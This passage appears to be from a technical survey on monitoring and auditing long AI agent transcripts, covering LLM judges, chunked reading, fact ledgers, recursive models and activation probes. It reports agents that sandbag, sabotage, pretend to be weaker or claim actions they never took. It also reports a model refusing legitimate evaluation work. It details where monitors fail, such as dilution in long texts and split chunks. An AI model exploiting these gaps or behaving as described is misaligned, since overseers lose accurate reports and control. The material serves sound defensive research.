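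The judge gave verdicts on both the faulty transcript and its clean twin for 251 of the 300 faults. In 151 of these pairs, the reply was unchanged and the verdicts always matched, so these pairs add nothing to the difference in flags. In another 50, the agent stopped early and sent a holding message. The judge flagged all 50 faulty transcripts and 17 of their clean twins, a difference of 33. In the last 50, the reply included an invented promise. The judge flagged 25 of the faulty transcripts and 17 of their clean twins, a difference of 8. The total difference is 41 out of 251 pairs, or 0.16, although the judge's recall over all 300 faults was 61%.

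Recall can change when the judge's ability doesn't. After an update to the software running the model, recall on the four types with unchanged replies fell to between 20% and 26%, although the model and prompt were the same. Paired discrimination was zero before and after the update. An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

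When the 14B model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs, so paired discrimination was 1. The instructions mattered too, because the same model scored 0.69 when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. A hundred clean runs are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, and at that rate precision would be only 55% if 5% of runs were faulty.

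The step-by-step judge was poor at comparing the reply with the record. It flagged one of the four invented promises in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the transcript. The judge went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure. The contradiction spanned only about a page of text, and the judge overlooked it because it was checking something else.

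Mohammadi's runs are short and artificial, and faults that models make on their own can be harder to detect. When the 14B model acted as the support agent in 60 runs, it stopped early in 13, and the step-by-step judge caught 6 of those. The judge had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had planted.

### How much a monitor could detect

A simple bound applies to every monitor that reads one transcript at a time. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states it in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad runs that a monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves:

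$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions over transcripts for clean and bad runs. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much they differ. It is 0 when clean and bad runs produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 when no transcript could come from both. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2, so the bound means that recall minus the false positive rate can't exceed TV. For the support-desk judge that received only unchanged replies, TV was 0.

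Models often do much worse than the bound allows. Xu tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on conversations in which an assistant might give a user someone else's data. Some leaks were obvious, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, and a 20-line program could identify all of these obvious leaks. The models averaged 58.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Telling them to check whether the value was the right kind raised the average to 83.8%. These conversations are much shorter than a coding transcript, but the result gives another reason to tell a monitor exactly what to check.

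### Clean twins with a newer model

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) used pairs to test judges based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. They planted 13 kinds of fault in the work of a personal assistant, making 637 pairs. The table shows some of the results. Autorubric reads only text, while Gandalf can inspect the files and data an agent leaves behind. Sauron, the researchers' own system, searches both the trace (their word for the transcript) and the final data instead of reading everything at once.

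| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean twins flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, without the trace | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Autorubric, with the full trace | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf, without the trace | 52% | 43% | +0.09 |
| Gandalf, with the full trace | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |

Without the trace, both rival judges could barely tell faulty runs from their clean twins. They flagged about half of the faulty runs and a similar share of the clean ones. A good model with the full trace does far better, but it still misses a substantial share of the faults.

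When the agent's claims conflicted with the final data, Autorubric with the full trace scored −0.94, meaning that in nearly every pair it flagged the clean twin and not the faulty run. A judge that couldn't tell the twins apart would score about zero, so something in the clean runs must have led Autorubric to flag them. Sauron scored 0.90 on these pairs. Sanayei and colleagues mostly work at Scale AI, which developed Sauron, so independent tests may be less favourable.

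These runs are also fairly short. In a separate sample from the same collection, the median run had 53 recorded events, including 20 tool calls. The same subtraction would work for Martin and Roger's padded transcripts, because each can be compared with the same long transcript without the bad action. For the monitor that detected only 5% of the bad actions, the difference would be 0.03 if it flagged 2% of the transcripts without them, and 0.05 if it flagged none.

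### Finding the faulty step

After a monitor flags a run, someone still has to find where it went wrong. One test of this is Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs by multi-agent systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the reader names that step. Agent accuracy requires naming only the right agent, which is easier because one agent may have taken many of the steps.

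A reader can score well on step accuracy without reading anything if the mistake is usually in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares published scores with three fixed rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. The table gives the paper's figures for the two parts of Who&When.

| Part of Who&When | Best fixed rule | Best published reader | Difference |
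|---|---|---|---|
| Systems generated by an algorithm | 16% | 52% | +36 points |
| Systems designed by people | 12% | 28% | +16 points |

The best readers clearly get some information from the text, but they still name the wrong step in about half of the runs in one part and nearly three-quarters in the other. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 50.0% and an agent accuracy of 72.3% over two sets of runs, after filtering out irrelevant parts of the trace. Filtering raised step accuracy by 8.1 points for the paper's best method and by 13.6 points for GPT-5.

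On other data, one of the fixed rules did better than any reader Naagarajan and Streif tested. In three sets of failed customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. This is because most of these agents gave up while success was still possible, and by convention the label for such a run goes on the point where the agent stopped trying.

They checked this by replaying runs. For each failure, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. On those failures, naming the last step did little better than chance.

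The missing chapter on bridge 7 posed the same difficulty. An omission has no location in the text, so a reader who understands what happened can still mark it in a different place from the answer key. On one set of runs, telling a judge to put the label where the agent gave up raised its accuracy from 41% to 85%.

Deliberately introducing the fault avoids some of this ambiguity. *Who&When Pro* (2026) exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, then inserts an error, so the faulty step is known. It has 12,326 failed runs made this way, based on 26 existing tests.

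TRAIL instead asks readers to find every error in a trace. It has 148 traces with 841 errors that agents made by themselves. In Naagarajan and Streif's count, 81.1% of the 143 traces they examined contain errors in more than one place. Of the 148 traces, 117 come from GAIA, a set of general research tasks, and 31 from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Sanayei and colleagues published these results in October 2026, all with GPT-5.6 Sol:

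| Reader | GAIA: right place | GAIA: right place and type | SWE-bench: right place | SWE-bench: right place and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's judge, which reads the trace once | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Gandalf | 53% | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

In a single reading of a programming trace, a strong model locates only about a fifth of the errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes the SWE-bench traces as markedly longer than the GAIA ones, which may partly explain the lower scores. Programming errors may also be harder to locate, and the sample of 31 traces is small.

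TRAIL scores from different papers may not be comparable. Sanayei and colleagues count the share of annotated errors that a reader finds, so naming extra places does not lower the score. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* defines joint accuracy as the share of the reader's reported errors that match an annotation in both place and type. If a trace has four errors and a reader reports ten, three of them correctly, the reader scores 75% by the first definition and 30% by the second.

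## Reading in parts with chunks, ledgers and search

Monitors miss more bad actions as transcripts grow, so one remedy is to give the reader less text at a time. But splitting a text can also hide faults that show only when the reader compares distant passages. How well splitting works depends on how the auditor divides the text and uses the results from each part.

### Separate chunks

The simplest method is to cut the text into chunks and give each one to the reader separately, along with the auditor's instructions. The reader scores every chunk, say from 0 to 100. Software keeps the highest score and flags the text if that score passes a threshold. The auditor can then start with the highest-scoring chunk.

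Cutting 800,000 tokens into 50 chunks of 16,000 reduces the number of token pairs in full attention to 1/50. Repeating the instructions for each chunk adds only 100,000 tokens if they are 2,000 tokens long. Reading in chunks takes much less compute than rereading a transcript from the beginning at intervals during the run.

However, a chunk reader can find a contradiction between two passages only if both are in the same chunk. If a text is split into k equal chunks, two randomly placed passages have a 1/k chance of being in the same one, which is 2% for 50 chunks. Cutting the bridge report in half would be enough to separate the truck weights on pages 3 and 180.

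False alarms add up over chunks, as they do over repeated readings. If the reader wrongly flags a clean chunk with probability p, and the readings are independent, the share of clean texts it flags is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At a 1% false positive rate per chunk, a reader that splits each text into 50 chunks would flag about 39% of clean texts. The company with 980 clean transcripts would get nearly 390 false alarms, and even if the reader caught all 20 bad transcripts, only about 5% of its flags would be right. To keep the false positive rate for whole texts at 1%, the rate per chunk would have to be about 0.02%, and a threshold that strict would probably lower recall. Errors on real chunks aren't fully independent, so the false positive rate for whole texts should be somewhat lower than 39%.

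In a 30-hour project, a small team tested this method on 553 transcripts from MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts were up to 150,000 tokens long, and 293 were clean. In the other 260, the agent held back in one of six ways, usually because researchers had told it to. GPT-4.1 mini read each transcript once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages.

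| What the agent did | Share of the whole-text reader's misses that chunking recovered |
|---|---|
| Deliberately solved only part of the task | About 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused to do the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | Small gain |
| Reasoned about matters unnecessary for the task | None |
| Gave up with resources left | None |

Chunking helped even though all the transcripts fitted easily into the model's window of a million tokens, possibly because the telling messages were close together and the rest of the transcript diluted them. The team didn't measure this. In the last two categories, both readings missed all 70 transcripts and scored them near zero. Giving a model less text at a time doesn't help if it fails to recognise the behaviour.

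The chunked reader didn't flag any clean transcript, so false alarms didn't accumulate, though the formula implies they can. With 293 clean transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. The project tested only one small model and one chunk size, so it doesn't show how much a leading model would gain.

### Overlaps and boundaries

Fixed cuts can split an event across two chunks. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) describes the usual remedy of letting consecutive chunks share some text. If each 20,000-token chunk shares 4,000 tokens with the next, any two passages within 4,000 tokens of each other (about six pages) appear together in at least one chunk. Catching the truck weights this way would take an overlap of 124,000 tokens, almost the whole report.

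If a text is k times as long as a chunk, two randomly placed passages have a 1/k chance of falling in the same chunk. Overlapping consecutive chunks by a fraction r of their length raises that chance to about (1 + r)/k. With k at 50 and an overlap of 20%, the chance rises from 2% to 2.4%. The overlap also multiplies the number of chunks by 1/(1 − r), or 1.25 here, which means more computation and more chances for false alarms.

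Overlapping the chunks brought little benefit in tests on other tasks. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026), overlaps of 10% to 20% changed the share of exactly correct answers by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The system in that paper used search to select a few chunks, so the result may not apply to an auditor who reads all of them.

Choosing better places to cut may help more. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examined a 780-page financial report in which the unit for a figure was typically 13 lines above it. With fixed-size cuts, up to 67.4% of the chunks that contained numbers lacked a unit. A method that recognised tables reduced this to 0.3%, but 27% to 30% of chunks still lacked the heading that gave the financial year. Similarly, a chunk of the bridge report might contain "20" without the column heading that identifies it as the truck's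 weight in tonnes.

A careless cut in an agent transcript can separate an action from its result. For example, an auditor who sees a delete command but not the error message after it can't tell whether the agent deleted anything. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that such cuts lead to wrong evaluations. Its trajectory analyser looks for safe places to cut, with a maximum chunk length as a fallback.

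### Layered summaries

Another approach passes information between chunks. The reader summarises each chunk, then merges the summaries in groups, repeating the merge until the result is short enough for a final verdict. The trajectory analyser just described is a variant that also carries a memory from earlier chunks into later ones.

The contradiction about the trucks can reach the final verdict only if both weights survive every layer of summaries. If each layer kept a given detail 80% of the time, both weights would survive three layers about 26% of the time. The model summarising chapter 11 doesn't have the introduction, so it has no reason to treat the truck's weight as important. Summaries can also change facts, as one did with the fictional doctor's year of birth.

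Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses in any method that reads chunks and merges the results. They write the share of a perfect score that the system achieves as

$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

Here ρ_task is the share of a perfect score that the best possible merger could achieve with perfect notes on each chunk. The factor ρ_agg is the share of this that the actual merger achieves with the same notes, and ρ_model is the share that remains when real notes replace the perfect ones. If the factors are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the system achieves about 40% of a perfect score. A flawless chunk reader would raise this only to 45%, because even perfect notes can't contain everything the task requires.

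The tests used five models from 2024 and 128,000-token inputs, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. For simple lookups, chunk size made little difference. Reading in chunks worked better than reading the whole text at once for summaries, for questions about a text and for finding, say, the second-smallest number in a list, but it worked worse when the model had to identify an unnamed character from clues throughout a script. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly marginal benefits.

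The instructions for each chunk reader also matter. To find the second-smallest number in a list, each reader has to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, since the two smallest in the whole list could both be there. If each reader returned only the second-smallest, the merger might not receive the answer. Similarly, an auditor should ask each reader for all the weights and dates in its chunk. A reader asked about contradictions will probably report none, because the conflicting statements may be in different chunks.

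### Ledgers of extracted facts

A ledger is a structured list of such facts. One model call extracts the facts and another judges them without the original text. An entry for the bridge report might be "load-test truck, 30 tonnes, page 3". Software can sort the entries by subject, which puts this one beside "load-test truck, 20 tonnes, page 180". With 2,000 entries of 30 tokens each, the ledger would have 60,000 tokens, less than half as many as the report. The judge could also read it one subject at a time.

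The judge can't use anything the extractor leaves out. The extractor may also drop a qualification, turning "about 30 tonnes, to be confirmed" into "30 tonnes", or file "the test vehicle" and the truck as different subjects. Extraction is probably the weak point when nobody knows which details will matter. The ConStory-Bench checker, which also extracts first, missed nearly half of the planted errors.

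The extraction stage that *Paranoid Monitors* added to its bank-transfer test produces a ledger of this kind. An extractor reads the whole transcript under instructions to act as a neutral log parser, and records facts relevant to one kind of violation. A judge then reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The agents' violations were of four kinds:

- paying an address that differs by one letter from the correct one
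- paying the wrong person when the user has named only a role, such as logistics lead
- splitting a large prohibited transfer into smaller ones
- using money from a budget category that the user has ruled out.

Each bad run had a matching clean run. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read runs of more than 50,000 tokens in the standard way, it gave bad and clean ones almost the same average score. With a ledger, the gap was more than 1.5 points out of a possible 4 for most kinds of violation. The paper reports improvements across seven Claude models, although the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on complex violations.

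The ledger had an advantage in this comparison because its extraction instructions were specific to each violation, while the standard monitor had to look for suspicious behaviour in general. The standard monitor was also told that actions without explicit authorisation weren't suspicious. These differences may explain why it had trouble with wrong recipients and ruled-out budgets at every transcript length. A fairer test would give a monitor that reads the whole text the same specific instructions.

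The lengthened runs also differed from the originals. Above 50,000 tokens, their sequence of actions was less than 50% similar for three of the four violations. For split transfers it was still 94% similar, so this objection matters less there. However, Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate 87% of the longest split-transfer runs, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. The neutral extraction instructions avoided the refusals but sometimes made the payments look innocent to the judge.

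This ledger divides the work, but the extractor still has to read the whole transcript. An extractor that read in chunks would avoid this, but the paper doesn't test one.

A judge that compares ledger entries in pairs can miss a conflict even when the ledger is complete, as with the three claims about when engineers tested bridges 7 and 8. Judging two halves of a set of claims separately also misses any conflict that depends on claims from both halves, as He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*.

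Their method, QXR, starts with a set of claims that a model has judged inconsistent. It splits the set and narrows down one part while keeping the other as background, so that conflicts between the two parts are not lost. With a perfect judge, locating a conflict of k claims among n takes on the order of k log n judgements, which is about 22 for two claims among 2,000, up to a constant factor. However, the judge first has to detect that the 2,000 claims contain a conflict, so the method helps more with locating conflicts than with detecting them.

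### Searching for each claim

A reader can also take one claim at a time and search the rest of the text for anything that contradicts it. The reader doesn't have to guess which subject to check, because the search covers every claim. The reader also has two chances to find a contradiction, since the search can start from either of the conflicting claims.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that looks for inconsistencies across English Wikipedia. For each fact, a model searches for relevant passages, reads them and decides what to search for next. It can also check whether two people with the same name are different people, or get an explanation of a technical term. After at most ten steps, it gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1.

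CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly sampled facts, and people confirmed 23 of them as real inconsistencies. So at least 3.3% of the sampled facts conflicted with something else in Wikipedia, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. About half of the flags were false alarms, often caused by people with the same name, acceptable rounding, or statements about different dates.

In a harder test with 478 facts, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%. This is the chance that an inconsistent fact gets a higher score than a consistent one, and guessing gives 50%. A simpler system that searched only once scored 73.0%, so the repeated searching added little. When building the test, Semnani and colleagues discarded facts for which an initial search found no relevant conflicting information. The test therefore leaves out contradictions that are hard to find by searching, which an auditor would most like to know about.

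Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. But if it took ten steps to check each claim and each step returned 15 passages, checking a long report with 2,000 claims would mean reading 300,000 passages, many of them repeatedly.

### Readers that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system, called an RLM, in which the model decides how to divide the text. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming session and initially gives the main model only basic information, such as the text's length and its first few words. The main model writes code to print an excerpt, search for a word or cut the text into parts, and this code can call a model on each part in a loop. The session stores the answers, and the main model receives only a short extract of whatever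 the code prints. The main model keeps writing code until it sets a final answer.

For the bridge report, an RLM could use a smaller model to list the measurements on each of the 183 pages, group the results by subject, and call a model again on each group. This would produce a ledger without anyone having designed one. But the RLM could also search for "truck", read three pages and stop. The design doesn't guarantee that it will read everything, so an auditor should check the log of what it opened.

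RLMs have done especially well on tasks that involve comparing pairs. In one test, the model had to find every pair of entries that met a stated condition in a 32,000-token text and list them all. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly. An RLM using GPT-5 scored 58.0, and 76.0 when the models it called could make further calls, down to three levels. Some of this gain may come from using a program to write the answer, because a program can print a long list of pairs much more easily than a model can. The test also specified what to look for, unlike an open search for contradictions.

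The basic RLM correctly answered 91.3% of questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, which are far too long for GPT-5's context window. An agent that summarised its context whenever it filled up correctly answered 70.5%. The median RLM run cost less than having GPT-5 read the text directly, but a few runs went wrong and cost much more, which raised the average.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other models and got less favourable results. On a simple needle test, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 100% to 85% as an RLM and Kimi K2 fell to 90%. On a task that involves labelling and counting almost every line, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it had scored zero at least partly because it wrote the answers it found in the wrong format. DeepSeek took 344.5 seconds per needle question with two levels of calls, compared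 with 3.6 seconds for a direct reading.

In one of those runs, DeepSeek was supposed to find "magic numbers" in the text but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data. An auditing model that did this could report a fault that isn't in the document. Wang ran each condition only once on 20 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Whole texts and parts compared

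*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison for contradictions. One of its tasks has 700 memos with 2,500 statements about people, organisations and objects. Fifteen memos conflict with what the others establish, and the reader has to name exactly those 15. None of them looks wrong on its own. For example, one memo names the teacher of a course, another puts that teacher's class on Monday, and a third puts the class of the course's teacher on Friday.

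GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of cases when it read everything at once, at $1.17 per case. As an RLM it succeeded in 92%, at $7.23. With mini-swe-agent, a simple tool that lets a model work with files and run commands, it succeeded in 100%, at $0.58. The cheapest approach is to turn the memos into a table of relationships once, essentially a ledger, and check new combinations against it.

The scoring makes whole-text reading look worse than it probably was. A reader that had a 95% chance of finding each of the 15 memos, and raised no false alarms, would get a perfect answer only 46% of the time. The memos also consist of neat relationships that a program can put in a table, which is harder with an ordinary report.

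OpenCode, another tool that gives the model files and commands, succeeded in only 10% of cases with the same model. Results on the other tasks varied just as much:

| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole text | RLM | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the conflicting memos | 44% | 92% | 10% |
| Find the people who meet several conditions | 58% | 44% | 56% |
| Trace a calculation through earlier results | 94% | 76% | 96% |
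| Find programs that do the same thing | 44% | 2% | 0% |

Mini-swe-agent had the best average over the four tasks, 68% compared with 60% for whole-text reading, but it scored only 42% on finding people. Weaker models gained more from tools. Qwen3.8-27B's average rose from 0% to 38.5% with its best tool. A company that audits with a small open model therefore has more reason to divide the reading than one that uses a leading model.

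*ChunkRank* (2026) also compared chunks with whole documents, using questions with known subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well with both when one passage contained the answer. When it had to combine passages, it answered 55.1% of questions correctly from whole documents and 34.6% from chunks. The documents averaged only 1,300 tokens and the chunks were limited to 256, so the result shows that splitting up evidence lowers accuracy but shows very little about long texts.

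In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), models that read long documents as page images scored 0.193 when they read in chunks and merged the answers, and 0.204 with a single request. Merging can't recover evidence that no chunk reader reported, according to the study. Search has a similar weakness. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), agents passed good material to the model only when their search found every necessary page. Models that read the documents directly got worse as length increased, even with million-token windows.

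How the reader searches also makes a large difference. On the 780-page financial report, a standard search by similarity of meaning led to correct answers for 15.7% of 51 questions. A model that could repeat that kind of search answered 27.5% correctly, and one that used simple operations to find and read parts of the text answered 58.8% correctly.

### Which design suits which fault

Reading chunks separately works for faults that a single passage can show, such as the crack in chapter 3 or one forbidden action in a transcript. Each chunk should come with the rules and with any headings it depends on, and cuts should not separate actions from their results. The auditor should set the flagging threshold based on the false positive rate for whole texts.

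For the truck weights, a ledger built from chunks is better. A search that starts from individual claims can then catch some of the pairs filed under different subjects in the ledger. A coding agent or an RLM can do both jobs, but the gap between mini-swe-agent and OpenCode means a company should test the exact combination of model and tool. If the report fits in the context window, reading it whole is a useful extra check for conflicts that depend on inference, such as the photograph taken by headlamp.

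Detecting the missing chapter on bridge 7 also calls for a ledger, here a record of which bridges each chunk covers. Software can compare that record with the twelve bridges listed in the introduction. Readers who had the same list but saw only one chunk each would report most of the chapters as missing. Search alone is risky, because an empty result may mean that the chapter doesn't exist or that the reader searched for the wrong words.

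Layered summaries can give a chunk reader useful background, but on their own they aren't suited to finding any of the four faults. They are especially poor at revealing the biased rounding, because a summary will probably keep the rounded results and drop the original measurements. A ledger can record both figures for every borderline case, and software can count how many were rounded towards a pass. The same approach works for an agent that splits a prohibited transfer into small payments, since a program can add up the amounts even when each payment is in a different chunk.

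## Reading a model's activations over long inputs

An auditor can use a model's activations as well as the text. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token in each layer. A probe is a small classifier that scores these numbers, token by token, as the model runs. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Because the model already computes the activations, a probe adds very little computation, whereas a text-based monitor processes the whole text again.

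### Averages and maxima

The simplest design is the linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give its formula for a text of n tokens as

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j in one layer, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns in training. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's score. It then averages the scores of all the tokens and flags the text if the average passes a threshold.

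Suppose the threshold is 0, and a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 8 each, while every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 3, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is −1.995, which no practical threshold could separate from the −2 of a prompt with nothing harmful in it.

Taking the highest token score solves this problem, because the maximum is 8 at either length. But the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, as it does with the number of chunks. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probe flags 0.1% of clean 1,000-token texts, 9.5% of 100,000-token ones and 63% of million-token ones.

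### Probes on inputs of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on long ones. They made the long attack prompts by putting a harmful request at the start or end of a large body of code, or just before the last part of it. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

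They compared several ways of combining token scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with learned softmax weights that favour the most relevant tokens. A moving-average probe gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, and keeps the highest average it reaches. The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so the probe behaves almost like a maximum. MultiMax has several heads that each score the tokens differently, and it adds up the highest score from each head.

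The design they selected for further tests takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then keeps the highest:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f(S) = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

Each v is a token's score, and each α is that token's weight. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 8 and nine tokens scoring −2 average −1, which raises no alarm. The 50-token request still gives 8, no matter how long the prompt is.

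| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax, trained with the maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, trained with the maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
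| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The averaging probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would have had little warning that it fails on long ones. The maximum-based designs may raise some of their false alarms because Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds without using long prompts. Raising those thresholds could reduce the false alarms, but the probes would then miss more attacks.

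Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, and the ten-token windows gave similar results on long prompts. The activations take up a lot of memory. If one layer has 5,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, its activations for a single million-token prompt take up 10 gigabytes, and a training set needs thousands of prompts.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that a model had disguised as stories. Its overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The best results came from a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash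 alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on inputs, which is the study's main limitation for auditing. They didn't test whether a probe could flag a model's own output, or an agent's run partway through.

### When taking the maximum works

Other researchers disagree about whether taking the maximum over tokens is better than averaging. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) analyses how strongly a single training example can change a detector of false statements. The squared size of this training signal is larger with a maximum than with an average, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/s)², where T is the number of tokens and s is the number that matter. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 matter, this bound is 10,000, up to a constant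 multiple. However, the proof assumes that irrelevant tokens contribute exactly zero, which rules out the stray high scores that cause false alarms in long texts.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores through models' written reasoning. A running average responded less as the text grew, while scores from the latest token alone changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Taking each activation's highest value so far gave a stable signal, though not necessarily an accurate one.

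In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), by contrast, taking the maximum was worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC. But those probes were trained only on last tokens, so they weren't trained to score the rest of the text. The Gemini results also suggest that a probe should be trained with the same rule that will be used later, which cut MultiMax's false alarms from 44% to 8%. But this isn't a reliable fix, as the 82% for the version with 20 heads shows.

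### Finding invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes on what models write. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for the names, dates, citations and similar details in other models' answers and label each as supported or not. Their probe gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented detail:

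$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here h_i is the token's activations in a layer near the end of the model, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The score for a detail is the highest score among its tokens. This suits a phrase such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Because each maximum covers only a few tokens, false alarms don't accumulate over the whole answer.

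On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which needs more computation and measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers repeatedly, reached 0.71. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine details, the probe trained with the added layer components found 72% of invented details.

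That would still leave an auditor with many false leads. In a report with 1,000 such details, 50 of them invented, the probe would flag about 36 of the invented ones and 95 of the others. Some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, because the labelling system found only 80.6% of errors planted in a separate test and flagged 15.8% of unchanged details.

Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. The long answers were several paragraphs each, so these results are weak evidence of how probes would perform on a transcript of 800,000 tokens.

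The probe could help with the bridge report if the writer had made up an engineer's name or a safety standard. It is less suited to the truck weights, because 20 and 30 tonnes are both ordinary figures and the error is in the relationship between them. Obeso and colleagues say their method doesn't explicitly target errors of reasoning or text that contradicts a source the model was given. But the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 at recognising wrong answers to maths problems, so it may detect more than invented details.

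### Tracing attention through a long input

Once a reader flags a contradiction, an auditor may want to know which passages led to the flag. *TracLLM* (2025) calls this context traceback, and *AttnTrace* (2025) does it using the model's attention weights. Both start from an output, so they can help explain or check a flag, but they don't find contradictions the reader missed.

Examining all the attention weights is difficult because there are so many. For 100,000 tokens, the table of weights for a single head takes up 20 gigabytes, and even a small model has hundreds of heads. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from sparse attention to keep only the strongest links.

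*Stream* groups tokens into blocks, typically of 32. For each block, it divides the text into k sections, splits each section in half, scores the halves and keeps the best k. It repeats this until only k single blocks remain. The running time grows as T log T for a text of T tokens. The program then looks for the smallest k at which the model still writes the same next two tokens.

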